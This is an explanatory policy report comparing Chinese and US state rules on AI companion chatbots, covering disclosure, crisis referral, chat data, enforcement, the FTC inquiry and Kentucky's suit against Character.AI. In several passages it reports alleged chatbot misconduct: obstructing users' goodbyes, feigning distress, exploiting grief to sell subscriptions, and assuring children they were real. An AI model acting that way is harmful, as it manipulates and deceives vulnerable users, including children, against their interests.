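China's rules address a tactic that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, in which the chatbot tries to keep users talking when they say goodbye. When a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must promptly stop the service and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. If a typed goodbye counts as such a request, answering it with "one more thing" would break the rule. None of the three American laws bans the tactic.

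An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a companion more, but lawmakers removed those limits. According to CalMatters (2025), changes to the bill won over a technology industry group that had opposed it, while child safety advocates decided that it conceded too much. Two groups backed another bill, AB 1064, which EPIC describes as having more substantial limits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

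China also bans psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions and harms their legitimate rights. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the rule doesn't require significant harm, so it could more easily cover a companion that exploits a widow's grief to sell her a €70 subscription. But "unreasonable" is vague, and no regulator seems to have announced a penalty that would show how the term applies.

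Another Chinese provision forbids chatbots from generating content that leads or tricks people into revealing private information. Read broadly, it could rule out much of what makes people open up to a companion chatbot, including a friendly question about their marriage. Regulators will more likely use it against deliberate attempts to extract personal data.

California and New York require a provider to refer a user in crisis to a service such as a suicide hotline. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts. China requires more intervention: the provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user clearly shows that they are about to harm themselves, or faces a major financial loss. This could save a life, but it also means telling someone else about a conversation the user may have thought was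 private.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), by a researcher at Fudan University, compares China's draft with the New York and California laws and attributes the contrast to different views of the user. In this account, the American laws treat a relationship with a chatbot as the user's own choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the chatbot's design. Those values are partly political, since the rules also ban content that goes against "socialist core values".

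### Do reminders help people who already know?

Most people who open a companion app know they will be talking to a machine, so critics of disclosure rules can argue that the notices give users no new information. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues supports this criticism, since warm chatbots made people sadder about parting even though they knew they were talking to AI. Someone can accept that a companion isn't human and still believe it cares about them.

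The timing of the reminders weakens them further. New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Character.AI users typically spent two hours a day on the app, so a typical user would never see the three-hour reminder, even in a single session. California requires reminders at the same interval, but only for users the provider knows are minors. For adults, it doesn't require even the basic notice if the chatbot is obviously artificial.

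A reminder that the chatbot is not human could also hurt someone who turned to it because they have nobody else, for example if the message appears when they are distressed at night.

Still, some people are misled about whether they are talking to AI. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI alleges that its chatbots could assure children that they were real. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, one volunteer suspected that a texting partner was using AI but believed the denial. Utah requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI whenever a user asks, which is when the answer matters most. A company with customers to lose would probably follow such a rule, though a scammer would ignore it.

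Disclosure rules also cost companies little and are easy to enforce. A regulator can open an app and see whether it shows the notice, whereas proving manipulation may require internal records and experiments. In the United States, a law requiring a company to state a plain fact is more likely to survive a free speech challenge than one restricting what its chatbot says.

These are good reasons to require a notice, but not to rely on it. The notice also omits what users most need to know about their data, which is what company keeps the conversation and who else may receive it. This matters because many of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed trusted the companion more than the company behind it. None of the four laws requires the chatbot to display this information.

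### What the laws do about the data

New York's law includes memory in its definition of an AI companion but doesn't limit what the companion may remember or what the provider may do with that information. SB 243 also doesn't address whether providers may train on chats, use them for advertising or sell them. From July 2027, it requires providers to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information about users.

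California's general privacy law fills part of the gap by letting people have their data deleted, opt out of its sale and limit some uses of sensitive information. But it generally doesn't treat the transfer of customer data to a company's new owner as a sale, even in a bankruptcy. Someone who has opted out may therefore still have their chats go to a buyer such as the one that won the auction for Character.AI.

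Utah's law is much stricter for the few products it covers. A supplier may not sell a Utah user's messages or share them with third parties. The supplier may share identifiable health information in some cases, such as with a doctor if the user consents, or with a contractor that needs it to run the chatbot and follows federal health privacy rules. The law has no exception for a bankruptcy sale, so Utah would have a stronger objection to an auction of such chats than the states had to the Character.AI sale.

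The law also stops a supplier from using what people type to choose which products to advertise to them. For example, the supplier couldn't show someone an ad for a pottery class because they wrote that they were lonely. But a loophole lets a supplier use someone's messages to decide whether to show them an ad for the chatbot itself, though not to customise how the ad is presented. The supplier could offer a subscription just after a user has described a panic attack, as long as it doesn't tailor the offer to the attack.

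China's data rules cover ordinary companion apps. Providers must protect chats with measures such as encryption and access controls, and let users copy or delete their history. They need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from the chats. The draft published in December 2025 required consent for training on any interaction data, so the final version gives providers more freedom to train on the rest of the conversation.

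The same Chinese rules may leave users more exposed to the state. Users must register and give details such as their age and an emergency contact, and providers must keep network logs. Providers can't pass chats to third parties unless the law provides otherwise, so they could still have to hand them to the authorities. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is one of the bodies that issued the rules.

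### Who enforces the laws, and at what cost

Of the four laws, only California's gives users a right to sue. Someone injured because a provider broke SB 243 can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher, plus legal fees. If 10,000 users each proved that one violation had injured them, the provider would owe at least $10 million. Proving injury would be hard for an adult who merely wasn't shown a required notice.

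Only the attorney general can sue under New York's law, for up to $15,000 a day, according to New York Legislature's *Enforcement* (2025). The money goes to a suicide prevention fund. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine companies up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can make them give up money they earned by breaking the law. Selling the chats of 1,000 users could lead to fines of up to $2.5 million if each user counted as one violation.

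The fines under China's AI companion regulation are small. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, puts the usual maximum at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. The higher figure is about $30,000, the most New York can fine a provider for two days of violations. But Chinese regulators can also make a provider suspend new registrations or shut the service down. Companies that seriously breach China's general privacy law can be fined 50 million yuan or 5% of their annual turnover.

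The Chinese rules also require a provider to submit a safety assessment before launching a companion service, and again if the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has submitted the assessment. The three American laws mostly leave regulators or users to discover problems after launch.

### State laws passed in 2026

Other states have followed California and New York. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion laws in June, although it named only eleven. All the laws it counted require reminders and a crisis protocol. Connecticut and Washington require a reminder every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

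New laws in Oregon and Washington go further by limiting how chatbots keep minors engaged, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's bans, among other techniques, feigning loneliness or distress when a minor tries to end a conversation. Both states also let individuals sue, and in Oregon a violation can cost $1,000, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

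Restrictions on companion data are much rarer. The most likely example is California's SB 1119, which became law on 10 September, according to CalMatters (2026). The spring version of the bill would have banned targeted advertising to minors, including product placement in chats, and most selling or sharing of their personal information (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Lawmakers amended the bill before passing it, so the final law may not include these restrictions.

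*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* reports that the final law expands the state's protections for minors and requires independent child safety audits. The law belonged to a group of child safety measures that also included limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). If the data provisions survived, California now protects children's companion chats from advertisers and buyers, which SB 243 did not do. Adults would still depend on general privacy law.

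### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they run companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka, the maker of Replika, was not on the list. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, but it also covers how the companies make money from engagement and use or share personal information from conversations.

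The FTC issued these orders under its power to study an industry, so receiving one doesn't mean a company is suspected of breaking the law. The commission doesn't seem to have published any findings after 15 months, which isn't unusual. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

If the FTC published the companies' answers, they might show whether any provider chooses offers or messages using people's disclosures.

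The FTC can already act when a company breaks a promise about intimate data. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle an FTC case over sharing customers' health information with advertising platforms such as Facebook after promising to keep it private. A companion provider that did the same could face a similar case, but one that openly reserved the right to use chats for advertising would be harder to accuse of deception.

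### Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. This was the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), accuses the company of designing its chatbots to win users' trust and of exposing children to sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and psychological manipulation. In one case cited in the complaint, a girl mentioned wanting to kill herself about 50 times, and nobody alerted her parents or tried to get her professional help.

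Kentucky also says children could keep using open-ended chats by entering a false date of birth, even after the company said it had closed those chats to under-18s. This adds to the doubt about whether the bankruptcy sale will exclude minors' chats.

Kentucky's suit against Character.AI alleges breaches of both privacy and consumer protection law. The state's Consumer Data Protection Act requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, such as a mental health diagnosis, and a parent's permission before processing data from a child they know is under 13. The act took effect a week before Kentucky sued, so it could support claims only about how Character.AI handled people's data from January 2026 onwards. Kentucky can challenge earlier conduct under its older consumer protection law.

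Kentucky wants the court to ban the practices permanently, impose civil penalties and make the company give up the profits it earned from the practices. No judgment or settlement seems to have been announced, so the state's claims remain allegations. Character Technologies' bankruptcy doesn't necessarily stop the case, because governments can usually continue lawsuits that enforce public protection laws. But Kentucky would have to seek any money alongside the other creditors. A ban would also achieve little once someone else runs the app, unless it bound the new owner too.

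### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Congress has not passed a companion chatbot law. In October 2025, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The ban would keep the most intimate apps from collecting children's conversations, but providers could still collect adults' conversations. Another proposal, the CHATBOT Act, would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, according to Orrick.

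The larger dispute is over whether states should regulate AI at all. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. When the idea returned that autumn, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, as Bloomberg Government reports.

President Donald Trump then tried another approach. In December 2025 he issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but leave those on child safety in place. In March 2026 the White House published its proposals for Congress, and more than 50 Republicans resisted the plan to override state laws, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026).

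An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the companion laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Comprehensive federal AI legislation was still stalled in June, according to MultiState, and California passed SB 1119 three months later. Even if Congress overrode state AI laws, the exception for child safety would probably protect rules about minors. A law like Utah's, which protects adults' conversations, would be at greater risk.
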